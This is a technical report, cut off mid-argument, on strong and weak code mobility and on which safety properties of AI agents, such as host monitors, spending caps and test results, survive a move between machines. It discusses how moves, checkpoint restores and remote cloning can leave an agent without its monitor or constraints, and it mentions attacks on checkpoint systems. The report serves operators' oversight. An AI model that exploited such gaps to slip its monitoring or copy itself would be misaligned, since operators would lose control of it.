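# Strong and weak code mobility for AI agents: which safety properties survive a move between hosts

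## Strong and weak mobility as defined in 1998

Code mobility is the ability of a software system to change, while it runs, which machine executes a given piece of its code. A web page that sends a script to a browser uses a simple form of it, while a program that stops halfway through a task and resumes from the same point on another computer uses a more demanding form. Code mobility matters again because operators of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses each next action, sometimes save an agent in the middle of its work and resume it on a different machine. They may have tested the agent, granted it permissions and set up a monitor on the first machine. Whether the test results, permissions and monitoring still apply on the second depends largely on what was transferred in the move.

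Computer scientists worked out a vocabulary for code mobility in the 1990s. Its best-known form appears in *Understanding Code Mobility* (Fuggetta, Picco and Vigna, 1998), published in IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering. Well before then, operating systems researchers had built process migration, which transfers a running process to another machine together with its links to open files and system settings, so that it resumes as if it had not moved. They mostly aimed to spread load across a small network, and they could assume fast links, trust between machines and, often, identical machines. The newer mobile code systems ran across the Internet, where machines are managed by different authorities that trust one another to different degrees. These systems also let the programmer control when and where code moved.

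Several builders of mobile code systems said that their systems moved a program's state with its code, but they did not agree on what that meant. Fuggetta and colleagues objected that some of these systems only let the programmer pack part of a program's data before sending the code, while others transferred the whole running image. To distinguish the two cases, Fuggetta and colleagues first had to define what a running program consists of.

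### The parts of a running program

The basic object in the 1998 model is the executing unit, a single sequential flow of computation, such as a simple process or one thread of a larger one. It runs on a host, which is a machine together with the runtime software that executes the program (the paper's term is "computational environment"). The host also holds resources, which are things that several executing units can share, such as files.

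An executing unit has a code segment, which is the fixed description of its behaviour, and a state, which has two parts, the data space and the execution state. The data space contains the references that the unit uses to reach resources. The execution state holds private data, which no other unit can share, and control information, which records where the unit is in its work. Control information includes the instruction pointer, which marks the current place in the code, and the call stack, which lists the routines still in progress and where each will return.

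Fuggetta and colleagues give the example of an interpreter running a script in Tcl, a scripting language. The script is the code segment. The data space is the variables that hold file handles, plus the references to system environment variables that the interpreter uses. The execution state is the program counter and call stack that the interpreter maintains, plus the script's other variables. If the script is counting lines in a file, the running count belongs to the execution state and the file handle belongs to the data space. The file itself is a resource on the host and is part of neither.

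Two years earlier, *A Characterization of Mobility and State Distribution in Mobile Code Languages* (Cugola, Ghezzi and colleagues, 1996), a forerunner of the 1998 paper, had limited the execution state to control information. It placed all the data a program could reach, including the local variables of its active routines, in the data space. An undated *Glossary* by Cardelli, Cugola and colleagues also uses the narrow sense. Under the 1996 definition, a system could transfer the full execution state of the line-counting script and still have to settle separately what happened to the count, which the 1998 definition includes in the execution state. The 1998 definition suits a discussion of interrupted work better, because a program that recovers its place in the code without its private data cannot usefully continue.

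### Two kinds of mobility

In the 1998 definition, strong mobility is a system's ability to move both the code and the execution state of an executing unit to a different host. Weak mobility is the ability to transfer code between hosts, possibly with "some initialization data", but without execution state. A program therefore resumes where it stopped after a strong move but starts afresh after a weak one.

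Whether a move is strong or weak depends on who restores the program's execution state, not on how much data moves, so a weak move can carry a very large file of intermediate results. Under strong mobility the runtime software restores the state, while under weak mobility the programmer must write code that rebuilds it from whatever data was sent. Anything the programmer forgot to include is lost. A well-written program may resume close to where it stopped, but the system doesn't guarantee this.

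Telescript and TACOMA were the paper's contrasting examples. General Magic developed Telescript for electronic marketplaces, and Telescript agents are threads. According to Cugola and colleagues, an agent moves by executing the "go" operation. The system discards the agent's image at the source and rebuilds it at the destination, where execution resumes from the instruction after "go". An agent halfway through a list of shops would continue from the same point in the list after the move.

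TACOMA, a joint project of the University of Tromsø and Cornell University, extended Tcl so that one agent could request the execution of another on a remote host. The first agent copies the second one's code and initialization data into a data structure called a "briefcase" and sends it to the remote host, which creates a new executing unit to run the code. Fuggetta and colleagues concluded that TACOMA agents cannot migrate once they have started executing.

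The TACOMA project's *Project Overview* instead says that an agent "may explicitly migrate to other hosts in the network during execution". The two accounts probably describe the same mechanism. An agent that packs its results into a briefcase, launches a successor on another host and then stops has migrated in the everyday sense, though no execution state has moved. The 1998 paper disputes the claim that TACOMA, among other systems, moves state. A developer's statement that agents "migrate" therefore does not show which kind of mobility a system has, because that depends on what the runtime software transfers.

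Strong mobility takes two forms, migration and remote cloning. Migration suspends the executing unit, transmits it to the destination and resumes it there. Remote cloning creates a copy at the destination while the original stays on its current host, so both units have the same execution history up to that point. Telescript supported both, with a "go" operation for migration and a "send" operation that transmitted clones of an agent to one or more destinations.

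Either form can be proactive or reactive. In a proactive move, the executing unit determines the time and destination. In a reactive move, a different unit with some relationship to it triggers the transfer. The paper's example is a unit that manages a group of roaming units. Locus, an older distributed operating system, allowed something like both, since a process could request its own migration or an external signal could trigger it.

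The mechanisms for weak mobility are more varied. A unit can fetch code from elsewhere or send code out. The unit that requests the transfer may wait until the code has run or continue in the meantime. If it continues, the code may run on arrival or only once some condition holds. The code may be standalone, in which case the destination starts a new unit to run it, or a fragment that the host links into a program already running there. Linking a fragment adds code to a program without moving any program between hosts, so weak mobility covers software extensions and updates as well as programs that restart on another machine.

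### What happens to files and other resources

Whether mobility is strong or weak does not determine what happens to the data space. A program arriving on a new host still has names for files, devices and services on or near the old one. Each such reference is a binding, and the system has to rearrange the bindings on arrival. Fuggetta and colleagues treat this as a separate problem whose solution depends on the resource and on how the program refers to it.

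The first step is to determine whether the resource can be moved. The paper models a resource as a triple ⟨I, V, T⟩, where I is a unique identifier, V is the value and T is the type. The type determines the structure of the resource's contents, its interface, and whether it is transferable in principle. For example, stock data is probably transferable, while a printer probably isn't. Transferable resources are either free or fixed. A fixed resource is one that the application's designer has permanently tied to one host. A designer might fix a huge database because sending it over the network is possible in theory but might take too long to be worthwhile.

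The kind of binding depends on what the program needs from the resource, and the three kinds match the three members of the triple. A program bound by identifier needs one particular resource and cannot use a substitute, as when it must add entries to one company ledger. A program bound by value needs only the contents, so an identical copy will do, as when it consults a table of tax rates. Binding by type is the loosest, because the program can use any resource of the right kind, whatever its identity or contents, as when it needs a screen to display a message.

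The system can then choose a treatment. It can move the resource along with the program, copy it, re-bind the program to an equivalent resource at the destination, remove the binding altogether, or leave the resource where it is and give the program a network reference that points back to it. The usual pairings are these:

| Binding | Usual treatment | If that is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| By identifier | Move the resource with the program | Keep a network reference to the original |
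| By value | Copy the resource | Keep a network reference to the original |
| By type | Re-bind to a local resource of the same type | Re-binding fails if the new host has none |

Each way of handling a resource has a drawback. If the resource moves with the program, other programs on the old host that were using it will fail the next time they try to access it, unless they get network references to it. Copying the resource creates two versions that can diverge. A network reference spreads the program's data space over several machines, which makes the data harder to keep consistent, and the program still depends on the old host.

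The paper calls the mechanisms for moving code and execution state "orthogonal" to those for managing the data space, meaning that a designer can combine any choice of one with any choice of the other. An earlier comparison of eight languages by Cugola and colleagues supports this. They classed three of the languages as strong, and each of the three treated resources differently. Telescript moved the objects an agent owned and left behind any it referred to that belonged to others. Tycoon, a language from the University of Hamburg, copied resources. A moving Tycoon thread could also name the types of resource it would need, and the system checked before departure that the destination offered them. Agent Tcl, from Dartmouth, moved everything except references to the local file system.

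Of the five weak languages, Obliq did the most to preserve bindings. When an Obliq program sent a procedure to another machine, Obliq turned the procedure's object references into network references, so each use of an object became a call back to the machine it came from. Obliq could therefore start a procedure from the beginning with every reference intact, whereas Agent Tcl, a strong system, could resume a program at exactly the right instruction but without its file references. An operator who knows that a move was strong can conclude that the program kept its place, but not that "the accounts file" still means the same file.

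The classification also deliberately leaves out security. Fuggetta and colleagues write that they deal only with issues strictly related to mobility, name security among the aspects they put aside, and mention ongoing work on a similar framework for those aspects. Their definitions cover what a system transfers, but not whether a permission granted on one host should be valid on another, or whether a test passed before a move is still good evidence after it. Anyone who uses the strong/weak distinction to answer such questions is going beyond its original purpose, and has to supply the argument that connects it to them.

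### What became of mobile code

Picco and Vigna, two of the three authors in 1998, returned to the subject with Carzaniga in *Is Code Still Moving Around?* (2007). The paper looks back on the decade since their conference paper *Designing Distributed Applications with Mobile Code Paradigms*, which compared ways of structuring an application around moving code. They describe the retrospective as largely a collection of personal opinions, so it is best read as testimony from people who had been close to the field.

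They concluded that the mobile agent design, in which a running program travels with its code and intermediate results, had "virtually no real-world application to date". The designs that move only code, for which weak mobility is enough, had done better. Code on demand, in which a client downloads code and runs it locally, had become by far the most widely used, mainly through the JavaScript in web pages. Remote evaluation, in which a client sends code to run where the data is, was still used for much the same jobs as in 1997, including database queries and printing.

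Part of the explanation was weak demand. Enthusiasts had expected agents to save bandwidth by moving to the data instead of fetching it, but an agent that collects results carries more data at every hop and can use more bandwidth than it saves. Customising a remote service rarely required moving a running program, because sending code was usually enough. Agents were thought to have advantages in network management, where an agent looking for the most heavily loaded connection needs to carry only one number, but such cases were considered rare.

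A list kept at the University of Stuttgart counted 72 mobile agent systems in 2000, most of them written in Java, which supports only weak mobility. To provide strong mobility, some developers modified Java's runtime software, which made their systems less portable. Others rewrote programs to save their own state, which made the code much larger. The easiest option was to declare strong mobility unnecessary and leave the extra work to application programmers. Carzaniga and colleagues compare Telescript with Aglets, probably the most popular of the Java systems. Telescript had strong mobility, resource control in the runtime software and ownership rules that determined which objects moved with an agent. Aglets had weak mobility and no resource control in the runtime software, and developers using it had to handle security and bindings explicitly. Aglets, the later system, therefore gave its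 users less support than Telescript on both dimensions that the 1998 paper had separated.

Carzaniga and colleagues put most weight on complexity. An administrator can work out in advance where stationary programs will run, but it is much harder to update or remove an agent running at an unknown location. Access control is also harder, because an agent has several identities that might matter, including its developer, the person who dispatched it and the last host it visited, and a malicious host can alter the agent on the way. They write that security was "arguably" the primary reason mobile agents failed. But they say it is difficult to tell whether the lack of a reliable and secure platform held back applications or the lack of applications kept anyone from building such a platform. They also allow that ten years may be too short to judge an idea, since some apparent dead ends have found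 successful uses much later, in other contexts.

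## What counts as execution state in an AI agent

Fuggetta and colleagues described programs that each ran on a single host, where the runtime held both the program's data and its place in the code. An agent built on a language model usually runs in two places. The harness, which is the software that builds the model's input, runs tools and stores the agent's progress, might run on a laptop or a rented server. The model typically runs on a provider's machines, which serve many harnesses at once. "Moving the agent" can therefore mean moving the harness, the model's computation, or both.

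The two halves work in a loop. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, write an agent's state at round r as

Sᵣ = (G, Cᵣ, Mᵣ, Toolsᵣ, Eᵣ)

where G is the user's goal, Cᵣ the conversation so far, Mᵣ memory and retrieved documents, Toolsᵣ the available tools, and Eᵣ the environment, including files, databases and the clock. The harness turns this state into a single text and sends it to the model. It parses the model's output into an action, such as a tool call, carries out the action, and adds the result to the state for the next round.

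In the 1998 model, an agent's goal, conversation and memory are private data, so they belong to the execution state. Its tools belong mostly to the data space, because a tool is a reference the agent uses to reach something else. Files, databases and the clock are resources, which the model places outside the program.

### From program parts to agent parts

A fuller mapping has to include several things that the tutorial's five symbols leave out or combine.

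| Part of the agent | Closest 1998 counterpart | How a new host can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Code segment, or a resource if a provider runs the model | Load the same version, or call the same provider |
| Harness code | Code segment | Install the same version |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Code segment, stored as text | Rebuild them from the same template |
| Transcript of messages, tool calls and results | Private data and some control information | Copy it |
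| Attention cache | Private data | Copy it, or recompute it from the text |
| Sampler state | Private data | Copy it, if the server exposes it |
| Hidden reasoning | Private data | Copy it, if anyone kept it |
| Running processes | Other executing units | Restore a memory snapshot, or start them again |
| Pending tool calls | Control information | Read them from a log, if the harness keeps one |
| Workspace files | Resources | Copy them, or reach them over the network |
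| Credentials | Part of the bindings in the data space | Copy them, or issue new ones |

Some of these assignments depend on how the operator runs the agent. Model weights are fixed and determine behaviour, so they are code if the operator loads them on its own host. If a provider serves the model, the harness holds only the model's name, and the model is a resource bound to that name. If the name is a general one, the provider can change which version it refers to, so the agent's weights can change even if the agent stays on the same host.

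An agent's progress through a task is also harder to locate than an instruction pointer. The harness is an ordinary program with an instruction pointer and a call stack. But the transcript may be the only record that the agent has written to three of five customers, and the model has to infer this again from the text at every call.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, each attention layer computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses again whenever it generates a later token. To avoid recomputing the keys and values, servers store them in the attention cache, which engineers usually call the KV cache.

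The cache is enormous compared with the text it comes from. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, analysed more than 121 million model calls from Microsoft 365 services. The production models are confidential, so they estimated memory use from the published design of Llama-2-70B. It has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and stores 128 numbers per head at 2 bytes each. Counting keys and values separately, this gives

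2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token.

By this estimate, the median session of Microsoft's Deep Research agent needed 25.7 GiB of cache at its peak. The text from which that cache was computed would take up about a third of a megabyte, at roughly four bytes per token.

The sampler state is tiny by comparison. At each step the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one using a pseudo-random number generator. The sampler state is that generator's current position in its sequence.

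### Moving only the transcript

Suppose an operator stops the harness on one host, copies the transcript to another, and starts the same harness there with the same model. This is a weak move for the harness, with the transcript as its starting data.

On the model's side, the same move looks almost like strong mobility, because the model's working state follows from its weights and the text. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that attention runs only backwards, so the cache entries for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A server that recomputes the cache from the text should therefore get the same entries as a server that saved them. If both servers use the same model and deterministic arithmetic, and always pick the most probable token, they produce the same output.

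Few ordinary programs have this property. Rebuilding a lost call stack from a log of inputs normally means running the program again from the start. Recomputing the attention cache is also a kind of replay, but it is safe because the transcript already contains the tool results, so no tool has to run twice. The serving software recomputes the cache without help from the application programmer, which was the mark of strong mobility in 1998.

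Engineers who run model servers already choose between sending the cache and recomputing it, based on which is more efficient. *OrchestrRL* (2026), which describes a system for training models across many machines, compares the two for a 32-billion-parameter model. Sending is generally faster when the cache is large, while recomputing is better when the cache is small or the network is slow, so the system picks the more efficient option each time.

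Until recently, sending a cache between datacentres was impractical. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describes how one cluster can process long inputs and send the resulting caches over ordinary Ethernet to another cluster, which generates the output. This depends on newer models in which most layers keep a small, fixed-size state instead of a cache that grows with the text. An internal trillion-parameter model took 7.4 seconds to process an input of 128,000 tokens and produced a cache of about 2.3 GiB. The case study's 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry that in about a fifth of a second if nothing else were using it. The cache sizes and processing times are measurements, but the paper's throughput gains are modelled from measured data rather than observed in a live deployment.

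An intermediate option is to send the exact cache for some layers and predict the missing layers from their neighbours, as *RISK-KV* (Wang, 2026) does. On three small models, Wang could omit 18% to 33% of the cache while changing perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.5%. Recovery was 1.5 to 3.3 times as fast as recomputing everything. Wang tested this on one machine with a history of only 512 tokens, so the speeds may not carry over to a real move.

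The model an agent calls can also change servers while the harness stays where it is. In the Deep Research data, about 3% of calls went to the same model on a different server endpoint from the previous call. When consecutive calls stayed on one endpoint, 89% of the context was already in the server's cache. After a switch within the same region, only 29% was, and the server had to recompute the rest. The switch would affect the harness only by delaying the response, if at all.

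A transcript is thus a good substitute for the attention cache, but it is a poor substitute for much else. A move that carries only the transcript can lose the following:

- The harness's own variables, such as a retry counter or a running total of money spent, unless its developers chose to save them.
- A pending tool call. If the harness records a call only when the result comes back, an agent stopped in between leaves no sign that it made the request.
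- Running processes. The transcript may include a message that a test server started successfully, but no such server exists on the new host.
- Workspace files and credentials, which the agent will try to use because the text refers to them.
- Hidden reasoning, where a provider withholds the model's intermediate reasoning or stores it separately. This matters if the old harness would have passed the reasoning back to the model on the next call. If the harness discarded it after every turn anyway, the move makes no difference.
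- The sampler state.

The text can change as well, because a harness often rebuilds part of the prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Test runs that crossed midnight therefore gave the model different inputs, and this alone changed the outputs on up to 37.6% of prompts. An operator who moves an agent overnight could cause the same thing without editing the transcript.

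### Sending a summary instead

Long transcripts are expensive, so a harness may replace the older part with a summary. In the Deep Research data, context shrank from one call to the next at least once in 91% of sessions with more than one call, and the median reduction left 24% of the earlier context. Arya and colleagues could not see what caused the reductions. Summarization is a likely cause, but truncation or a switch between models would look the same.

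The argument that a transcript is nearly sufficient does not hold for a summary. The new host can compute an attention cache for the summary, but it cannot rebuild the agent's previous cache without the original text. Even unchanged passages after the summary need recomputing. *Callo* (2026), a paper on serving edited contexts, explains that their cached entries no longer match once the preceding text or their positions have changed. A move that carries a summary is therefore weak for the model as well as for the harness.

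It also resembles the weak moves of the 1990s in that anything left out of the starting data is lost. In 1998, a programmer decided once what to include, in code that others could inspect. Here a language model usually makes that choice anew at each move, and its choices may differ.

How much goes missing is hard to measure. *Callo* cites a finding that removing redundant content cuts input by 40–60% without lowering the rate at which agents solve their tasks. But an agent can solve its task even after losing an instruction never to contact a particular customer. A harness can reduce the damage by keeping the full transcript in a file that the agent can search. The old text then becomes a resource, available to the agent only if the file has moved too and the agent searches it.

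### Why the same text can lead to a different action

A conventional program restored at a given instruction will execute that instruction next. Restoring an agent's text exactly gives no such guarantee, and sampling is the most obvious reason. Hydari and Iqbal write the model's output as

Yᵣ = D(P(· | Sᵣ), Rᵣ)

where P gives the probabilities of the next tokens, D is the procedure that picks among them, and Rᵣ is the state of the random number generator. If all of these are the same, and the arithmetic is too, then so is the output. A host that restores Sᵣ without Rᵣ draws a new sample.

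Even with the randomness removed, a model can produce different outputs from the same input because of rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Different chips add in different orders, and so does the same chip when it processes a different number of requests together. The differences are tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects all the text that follows.

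In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They always picked the most probable token and varied only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). For one reasoning model on competition mathematics, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in answer length. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic removed both differences on that test.

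Cooper and colleagues repeated the exercise on three types of Nvidia GPU with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models produced different text on at least two of the GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. On a single type of GPU, changes in the batch alone altered up to 25% of outputs. At about 1% of positions, the top two tokens were within 0.1 of each other on a logarithmic scale, and changing the GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.06. A long answer contains thousands of positions, so it will probably contain a near-tie.

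Their remedy fixes the order of addition in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. It brought the differences to zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and to a single problem in the twelfth. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that even unmodified serving software is usually repeatable, down to the last bit, provided that five things match:

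- the hardware model
- the exact weights
- the way the work is split across GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Two physical cards of the same model, rented from different companies, gave identical results except for a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

An operator with its own servers can match the first four on a new host. Batch size is harder to match because it depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. The cache raises a similar problem. *Vosti* (2026), on specifying deterministic model servers, notes that a server may share, relocate, evict or recompute a cached passage. These choices should affect only speed, but they can also change the results. A recomputed cache is therefore equivalent to the original in exact arithmetic but may not be identical in practice.

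An agent can produce different text from one run to the next and still take the same action. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs, using ordinary random sampling and simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between tool sequences was 0.87, while agreement on the arguments passed to the tools was 0.69. Most of the variation in arguments was harmless, such as a differently worded search. Variation in the choice of tools was associated with failure, as agents succeeded in 90% of runs where the sequence was consistent and 61% where it was not. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

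The consequences are larger when an argument is a medical order. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) compares repeated runs of clinical agents on the same cases and finds that even the content of an order can differ between runs. In three of the four experimental conditions, the runs typically diverged at the first step. Both studies started agents afresh instead of resuming them halfway, when a long transcript may or may not constrain the next step more tightly.

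All of this variation also occurs without a move. An agent that stayed on its original host would still have drawn a random sample, and its batch size would still have depended on other people's traffic. A good move can preserve the range of likely next actions, with roughly the same probabilities. Preserving the exact action the agent would have taken on the old host requires far more, and few operators of hosted models could arrange it.

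### What current systems save

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some or all of an agent's state, from which it can resume. *Heterogeneous Strong Computation Migration*, a survey by Milanés, Rodriguez and Schulze of methods for moving running programs between different kinds of machines, points out that restoring a saved computation on a different host amounts to moving it. Current checkpoint systems therefore show which parts of an agent an operator could realistically move.

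*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 such systems and groups them by whether they restore the framework's own record of progress, the files in the workspace, or the whole machine. It describes five in detail: LangGraph and CrewAI, which are frameworks for building agents; Hermes, a general-purpose agent; Cline, a coding agent that works inside an editor; and E2B, which rents out sandboxes, or isolated machines for agents to work in.

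| System | Scope | What a checkpoint holds | When the system saves | What a restore does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework | Messages, intermediate results, steps due to run next | After each round of scheduled steps | Runs all later steps again, including model and tool calls |
| CrewAI | Framework | Task progress, outputs, agent memory | By default, when a task finishes | Continues without repeating finished tasks |
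| Hermes | Workspace | Project files | Before file writes and recognised destructive commands | Restores the files and undoes the latest conversation turn |
| Cline | Workspace | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Restores the files, the history or both, as the user chooses |
| E2B | Whole machine | Files and memory, including running processes | When the developer asks | Starts a new sandbox from the snapshot |

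LangGraph comes close to strong mobility for the workflow because the framework itself restores the agent's place in it. That place is only approximate, since an agent that stops in the middle of a step starts the step again from its beginning. Milanés and colleagues describe a similar compromise in older systems, many of which allowed a program to move only at marked points in its code because an exact position on one type of machine had no equivalent on another. Adding points shortened the wait before the program could move but increased overhead. In an agent framework, the spacing also matters because repeating half a step may repeat a payment.

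The labels can also mislead, because a "whole machine" checkpoint holds the whole sandbox, which may not include the whole agent. If the harness runs elsewhere and controls the sandbox over the network, E2B's snapshot will contain the files and running processes but not the transcript. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the snapshot includes its variables and call stack but not the attention cache, which stays on a provider's servers. Workspace checkpoints have narrower gaps. Hermes, for example, skips any file larger than 10 MB and by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project.

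Wu and colleagues describe the general problem by treating the agent as a set of components, only some of which a checkpoint covers. A restore returns the covered components to their saved state, but the others may be in any state, and changes in the outside world are not reversed. The resumed agent may therefore have a combination of states that never existed before, and Wu and colleagues exploited this in attacks on three of the five systems.

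### A system that moves running agents

Checkpoint tools leave the move to the operator. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that performs the move. It is for long-running jobs on small devices, such as watching a camera or a power meter. A language model writes each agent as a Python program, which then runs under supervision, and repairs the code when it fails. Because the model acts mainly as a programmer, the running agent may have no attention cache to move.

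When told to migrate an agent, Wactorz first stops it, so that anything the agent writes while shutting down moves with it. It then sends the agent's saved state as structured text, sends larger items such as trained models in chunks, and checks each item against a digital fingerprint on arrival. The source keeps its copy until the destination confirms that the agent has started. If no confirmation comes, Wactorz tells the destination to drop the agent and restarts it on the source. Every move passes through a main machine. An agent leaving a device always restarts from the main machine's copy of its program, never from code that the device returns.

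Some state blocks a move because it cannot be converted to transferable data or rebuilt on the new host. Examples are an open camera handle, a network socket and an object of a type that the agent's own program defines. If the operator forces the move, Wactorz leaves these items behind and lists them. By default, it also limits the saved state to 8 MiB and the larger items to 64 MiB in total. The median attention cache in the Microsoft estimates is about 400 times the 64 MiB limit, but most agents' transcripts would fit within 8 MiB.

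In the demonstration, a Wactorz agent that counts how often a camera sees a person moves from a laptop to a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and the count continues. The agent restarts its program and keeps its count only because the program had saved it. This is a weak move with the saved count as starting data, whereas the running count of the 1998 line-counting script was part of its execution state. The agent still receives detections from the laptop because Wactorz agents subscribe to named topics instead of addressing each other directly, and the same name works from either machine. Kasnesis and colleagues report a single run of one scenario, so how often such moves fail is unknown.

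### Two kinds, or the ends of a scale

For any one part of an agent, mobility is still either strong or weak. With a shell, for example, either the system restores its memory or somebody has to restart it. The quality of what arrives can vary, as with Wang's partly predicted caches, but there is still a definite answer to who restores it.

But an agent has many such parts, each managed by different software, so moves of a whole agent don't divide neatly into strong and weak or fall on a single scale. A sandbox snapshot without the transcript keeps the test server running but loses the conversation, while copying only the transcript does the reverse, and neither move is stronger than the other. Only the extremes are easy to classify. The weakest move sends fresh code with no history, and the strongest transfers every part in the table that counts as execution state, which none of the systems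 here does.

Milanés and colleagues mention that some authors added a third kind, "full migration", for moves that also carry a program's references to files and other resources. Adding more kinds would not help much with agents, because there are too many possible combinations. Saying which part a move is strong for is more useful. Copying the transcript to a host with the same weights is strong for the conversation and weak for the harness's variables, and it does not carry over a pending tool call.

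## What it means for a safety property to survive a move

A safety property here is anything an operator relies on to keep an agent from doing harm, such as a good test result or a spending limit. Researchers in formal verification use the term more narrowly, for rules whose violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone, as when a payment exceeds the limit. Each safety property depends on only some of the agent's parts, and many also depend on things outside the agent, so knowing which parts reached a new host isn't enough to tell whether the agent is safe there.

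The example from here on is an agent that pays invoices. A company has given it twelve invoices and a cap of 10,000 euros a day. A manager approves each invoice, and a monitor on the host totals the payments and blocks any that would exceed the cap. Before deploying the agent, the company tested it on made-up invoices, and it refused to pay those with altered bank details. Today it has paid five invoices, totaling 6,200 euros. When the company moves the agent to another machine, the manager has approved the sixth invoice, for 1,400 euros, but the agent's records show no payment for it. The bank may or may not have received a payment request.

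### Survival as a matter of dependence

A safety property survives a move if it held before the move and each thing it depends on either moves unchanged or is replaced by the operator with something shown to meet the same assumption.

This report proposes a new definition for AI agents because Fuggetta and colleagues left security out of their classification. The nearest published idea is "execution continuity", from Wu and colleagues. It requires the states, decisions, assumptions and effects that an agent carries through a recovery to fit some valid history without a rollback. A recovery fails this requirement if it attaches a genuine malware scan to files the scan never covered. Wu and colleagues ask which dependencies must stay valid before anyone can safely reuse a security fact. This report applies the same question to moves, which can also change the host and the number of running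 agents.

A property can depend on six kinds of thing:

| Dependency | Examples | What a move can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | Harness version, model weights, prompt template | Carry it, or load the same version |
| Execution state | Transcript, harness variables, pending tool calls | Carry some or all of it |
| Bindings | Which bank account a name reaches, and with which credentials | Keep the binding, or make a new one |
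| Host | Runtime software, monitor, network restrictions, clock | Nothing; the new host must supply an equivalent |
| Past events | Payments sent, approvals given | Carry a record of them |
| Number of live copies | Whether another agent with the same history can still act | Leave it alone or change it |

The 1998 model does not include past events or the number of live copies, and no mobility mechanism transfers them. If the bank has paid the sixth invoice, that payment has happened whether or not a record of it reaches the new machine. Remote cloning changes the number of live copies without altering any copy.

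Designers can partly choose what a safety property depends on. If the agent enforces a payment cap of 10,000 euros a day by keeping a running total in its transcript, the cap depends on execution state and on the model's arithmetic. If a monitor on the host enforces the cap, it depends on the host and on the monitor's stored data. If the bank refuses payments that would exceed the cap, it depends on neither the agent nor its host, and it survives any move that keeps the same account.

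A property can also be true after a move without having survived it. If invoices seven through twelve total only 2,000 euros, the agent will stay under the cap even on a host with no monitor, but only by luck. When a property doesn't survive, the operator needs a new reason to believe it is true.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists have long used assume–guarantee reasoning for systems whose environment they don't control. They write E ⇒ M for the claim that a system satisfies M if its environment satisfies E. According to *A Logical View of Composition*, the system's obligations are void when its environment operates incorrectly. Some such condition is unavoidable because no system behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough, as *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) points out. Each component's environment includes the system's other components, and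 the method in *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) takes this into account. An AI agent's environment therefore includes its host, its tools and any copies of itself.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply this to agents that call tools. In one of their examples, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. Suppose this agent moves to a host whose policy service has last month's limits. It can now pay out too much without breaking its contract, because the guarantee applies only when the assumption holds. Their checker blocks an action if it detects that an assumption has permanently failed, but an outdated limit may appear valid.

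So a move can preserve E ⇒ M and still lose M. The implication is a property of the agent, so it moves with the agent's code and state. The operator cares about M, which also needs E to be true on the new host.

Another weakness of the plain implication is that it lets a system break its guarantee first, as long as the environment breaks its assumption later. An agent that overspent at noon would meet the specification if its new host failed at one o'clock. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, therefore prefer a stronger condition, under which the guarantee M must stay true at least one step longer than the assumption E. Under this condition, a fault after the move does not excuse a violation before it.

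*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives a full list of the assumptions behind an agent's guarantee. In its design, the agent attaches a machine-checkable proof to every tool call, showing that the call respects agreed limits, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. The guarantee rests on seven assumptions, including ones about the proof checker, the tool descriptions and the agent's isolation from everything but the Airlock. None of them requires the agent to be honest or competent. An operator could therefore replace the agent with a completely different one and the limits would still hold, but after a change of host or payment provider, whether they hold would need to be checked again.

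Their payment ledger shows how the dependencies of one property can be separated. For each payment, the argument is that

actual charge ≤ amount instructed ≤ amount reserved in the ledger.

Under the contract, actual spending does not exceed the sum of the reservations, which does not exceed the budget. The first limit depends on the provider, which must not charge more than the instruction allows. The second depends on the Airlock, which controls the ledger. Moving the ledger to a new host would not affect the provider's commitment, but the operator would have to show again that the new host records each instruction before sending it and that nobody else can issue instructions from the same account.

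Ciliberto and colleagues arrange such conditions in a tree so that, when a payment provider changes its access policy, they can trace which contracts relied on the old policy. An operator planning a move could use a tree the same way, starting from what the move will change.

Few AI agents come with proofs. For most, "shown to meet the same assumption" will mean a test or an argument, and some of these will be much stronger than others. The operator also has to list the assumptions by hand and may miss one.

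### Why a strong move does not guarantee safety

An operator who has arranged a strong move might reason as follows:

1. The move carries the agent's code and its entire execution state.
2. The same code in the same state behaves in the same way.
3. The agent behaved safely on the old host.
4. Therefore it will behave safely on the new one.

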